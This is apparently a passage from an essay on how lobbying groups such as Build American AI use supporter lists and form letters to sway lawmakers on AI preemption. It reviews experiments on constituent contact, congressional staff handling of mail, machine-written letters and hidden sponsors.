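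A senator would probably be harder to persuade. The Michigan bill attracted little publicity, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it. Bergan expects smaller effects on prominent and polarised issues. AI preemption is prominent, but it splits both parties, so more members may be open to persuasion than on a typical party-line vote. Both experiments were also small. Michigan has 148 state legislators, so an effect of 12 points reflects the votes of a dozen or so people.

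Legislators due to receive 65 calls were not detectably more likely to support the bill than those due to receive 22. If that holds elsewhere, a sponsor would gain more from a few callers in every district than from many callers in one, and a list of 500,000 would be far larger than it needs to be for this purpose.

Companies have a good reason to send constituents rather than speak for themselves. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which real lobbyists gave randomly chosen state legislators information about pending bills. None increased the legislators' public support. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature briefed members on bills to help veterans and had no effect. A legislative staffer gave the same information to other members, whose support rose by about 4 points after statistical adjustment.

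The other three experiments are less convincing because they counted how many legislators tweeted in favour of a college funding programme. In one, no legislators did, whether or not a lobbyist had written to them. But Camp and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan that compared messengers directly. Phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

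None of these experiments tested what happens when a lobbyist says that 500,000 people agree with him but those people stay silent. The nearest equivalent is a lobbyist making his case alone. In the four experiments by Camp and colleagues, this had no measurable effect, whether in person or by email.

### What congressional staff do with letters

In Congress, staff usually read the mail first. For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 senior staff members in 2017 about how their offices handle it. The offices log calls, emails and letters in a database, sort them by subject and position, and often screen out people who live elsewhere. Before a vote, staff can tell the member how many constituents wrote on each side. Someone on Build American AI's list who has never contacted the office is not counted.

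The researchers had also run an experiment as part of a 2016 survey of 101 senior staff members. They asked each person to imagine that the office had received letters about a bill, and varied the number of letters, how similar their wording was and who had sent them. Staff rated the letters from 1 to 4 in three ways. The table gives the averages, with higher numbers meaning more attention or trust.

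| Letters described | Likely to mention them to the member | Importance in advice on the bill | Representative of constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 2.08 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| 20 letters | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| 200 letters | 3.44 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Different wording | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| Similar wording | 2.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| From constituents | 2.92 | 2.53 | 2.23 |
| From employees of a large local company | 3.00 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
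| From members of a nonprofit citizens' group | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.94 |

Going from two letters to 20 made a clear difference to all three ratings. Going from 20 to 200 made staff somewhat more likely to mention the letters, but the change in the letters' importance rating was too small to distinguish from chance. This resembles the Michigan result, where extra calls added nothing. Similar wording lowered the importance rating by almost half a point. If the effects add up, 200 near-identical letters would be rated less important than 20 differently worded ones.

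The template letter on Build American AI's website will probably have little influence. Legislative staff told Henderson and colleagues that they paid little attention to prewritten emails. One chief of staff remembered answering such a message, and the constituent replied that they had never written, apparently having forgotten that they signed it. Mass mailings also reach House offices through a separate electronic channel, which was meant to help staff sort them but may make them easier to ignore.

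Letters from the nonprofit's supporters might also seem less representative than letters from its donors' employees would. Staff rated letters from members of a citizens' group the least representative and letters from a large company's employees the most, even though those employees have an obvious interest in pleasing their employer.

These answers came from about a hundred people considering an imaginary case, and staff may treat real mail differently. Form letters did better in an older survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, staff ranked them below personal messages and lobbyists, but most still gave them some influence. Claypool, in *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence*, cites a staff survey in which 88% said personalised emails influenced the lawmakers they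 worked for. However, Claypool was encouraging readers to send such emails, and staff have good reason to say they listen to voters.

The Public Affairs Council, whose members run high-volume messaging campaigns, published a summary of research titled *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*. The researcher, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, argued that the number of messages lost its meaning once an extra email cost almost nothing to send. The council called its own summary an oversimplification, but the reasoning is the same as Lyon and Maxwell's, that a signal anyone can afford to send does not show how strongly the sender feels.

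### How well staff know their constituents

A supporter count would matter less if offices already knew what their voters thought. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) used the same 2016 survey to test whether they did. They asked staff to guess what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys.

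Staff were poor at guessing public opinion in their districts. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73% to 95% across districts, and 91% of staff underestimated it in their own. 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic staff member underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, while nearly every Republican overestimated it. Staff whose bosses faced close elections were generally no better informed.

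Staff who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups tended to make larger errors. This alone does not show that the contact misled them, since offices choose whom to meet. In a separate test, the researchers estimated that about 45% of staff had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. The method let staff admit this without revealing their individual answers.

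Only 9.6% of the staff whom Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues approached took part. The five policies in their study were among the most discussed in American politics, and Congress had recently considered all of them. Staff probably know even less about what their voters think of AI preemption, on which the public has no settled view. Offices rarely commission polls on policy, so a lobbyist could fill that gap by bringing an impressive supporter count to a meeting, although nobody has tested whether staff would believe it.

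### Turning a list into letters

Build American AI says that its supporters contact Congress. The closest evidence on how many people on a list of supporters like this will do so comes from Britain. In July 2019 the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on leaving the European Union, had a website tool for writing to members of parliament (MPs). *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, studied 119,362 of the campaign's supporters who had not yet used the tool and whose MPs had not backed a second referendum. The campaign emailed four-fifths of them asking them to write, and did not email the rest.

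About 3.4% of people who got the email wrote to their MP, most within three days. Of the 23,873 people who did not get it, 29 (0.1%) wrote within a week. The emails produced roughly 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or about nine or ten per MP. Traffic on Britain's main independent site for writing to MPs did not change noticeably, which suggests that these people would not have written by another route.

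At the same rates, one email asking 500,000 supporters to write to Congress would produce about 17,000 messages, or 39 for each House district. Without a request, they would send around 600, and many offices would get one or none. So the owner of a supporter list can cheaply prompt many more letters whenever a vote approaches.

The 3.4% figure is probably optimistic for Build American AI. The British supporters had joined a campaign with a single clear demand at the height of a national crisis, and many had marched for it. People who gave their details to help American AI "beat China" may feel less inclined to write about state laws. Past donors to the British campaign were the only group more likely to write after learning that their MP disagreed with them. Build American AI's supporters do not donate. One of the researchers worked for People's Vote at the time, although the team had registered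 its hypotheses before the experiment began.

Thirty-nine messages would have been a lot in New Hampshire, but they might be little more than 1% of a U.S. House office's weekly mail. House offices received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and may get about 3,000 now, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. The essay estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages, with a plausible range from 810,000 to 17 million. By that estimate, 17,000 messages would have less than a 1% chance of changing the outcome.

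The estimate is very rough because it applies two experiments on state bills to all of Congress and assumes that people write their own letters. The essay's writer also supports stricter AI rules and was considering whether the method would be worth paying for. At the essay's estimated cost of $58 million, most of which is the value of volunteers' time, many campaigns could not afford a single vote. That cost would not rule out the method for Leading the Future's network, which had raised more than twice as much by February. The network also needs to persuade only undecided members, and messages to them would have more effect than average.

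### Letters written by machines

Lawmakers' staff discount letters with similar wording, but software can now vary the wording for free. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an early test by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner. In 2020 they had students write letters for and against policies on six subjects, including guns, health and taxes, then used the letters to train GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

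Legislators answered emails written by GPT-3 only about two percentage points less often than those written by students. The response rates were practically the same on guns and health, and differed by about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of GPT-3's mistakes revealed that a machine had written the email, as when it introduced the author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter".

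The students in the experiment were not writing to their own representatives about their own concerns, so it tested whether legislators could tell one kind of made-up letter from another. A reply is also a weak sign of influence, because many offices answer as a courtesy. Today's models are far better than GPT-3 and would make fewer errors like the single father named Rebecca. Legislators are probably more suspicious now, too. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) examines how awareness of AI affects the way people and officials communicate.

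Software that detects machine-written text would be only a partial remedy. Brookings cites accuracy of close to 90%. If an office received 1,000 emails, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector was right nine times out of ten on both human and machine text, it would correctly flag 90 machine-written emails and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 that people wrote. Even a correct flag would not prove that an email was fake, since a constituent with a strong opinion may ask a chatbot to express it.

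An organisation with a large list of real people is better placed to use this technology than a forger. It could offer each supporter a differently worded letter to approve and send. The letters would come from real constituents and avoid the penalty for similar wording, but take no more effort than a form email. There is no evidence that Build American AI does this. If such letters became common, lawmakers' staff would have to rely more on contact that still takes effort, such as meetings and phone conversations.

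### When the public learns who is paying

Experiments on the general public have mostly tested messages that hide their sponsors, and suggest that such messages can sway opinion. In a 2007 study of corporate front groups, whose names conceal the companies behind them, Michael Pfau and colleagues found that the groups' messages weakened support for policies people had initially favoured. When the researchers exposed the sponsors, opinion of those companies worsened. In a 2011 study by Charles Cho and colleagues, people who used astroturf websites about climate change became less certain about its causes and humans' part in it than people who used sites by genuine grassroots groups.

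Warning people in advance about paid comments may not help much. In a study published in 2021, Thomas Zerback and colleagues showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments like those that paid commenters post while posing as ordinary citizens. The comments shifted people's opinions and made them less sure of those opinions. Of three kinds of advance warning, only the one that rebutted the specific arguments gave any protection, and it soon wore off.

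These results apply more directly to the anonymous accounts on X and the unnamed sponsor of the influencer videos than to the supporter list. In each experiment, people read arguments without knowing who was really behind them. Build American AI published its supporter count under its own name, and the count is not an argument about AI policy. Readers might still take half a million supporters as a sign that the cause is popular and view it more favorably as a result, but none of the three studies tested that.

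Exposure can also harm sponsors outside the laboratory. Walker (2014), discussing a campaign by Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, argues that the most deceptive campaigns often backfire because journalists and rival groups are likely to uncover them. But he can cite only campaigns that were uncovered, so nobody knows how many succeeded undetected. Exposure also doesn't always do the sponsor much harm, as the telecoms companies behind the net neutrality comments found.

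The practice Transformer's article revealed was milder than running a front group, and many readers will regard advertising for supporters as ordinary politics. A congressional aide who read the article had reason to give the count less weight, but much less reason to dismiss a constituent who later called the office and could explain in their own words what they wanted.
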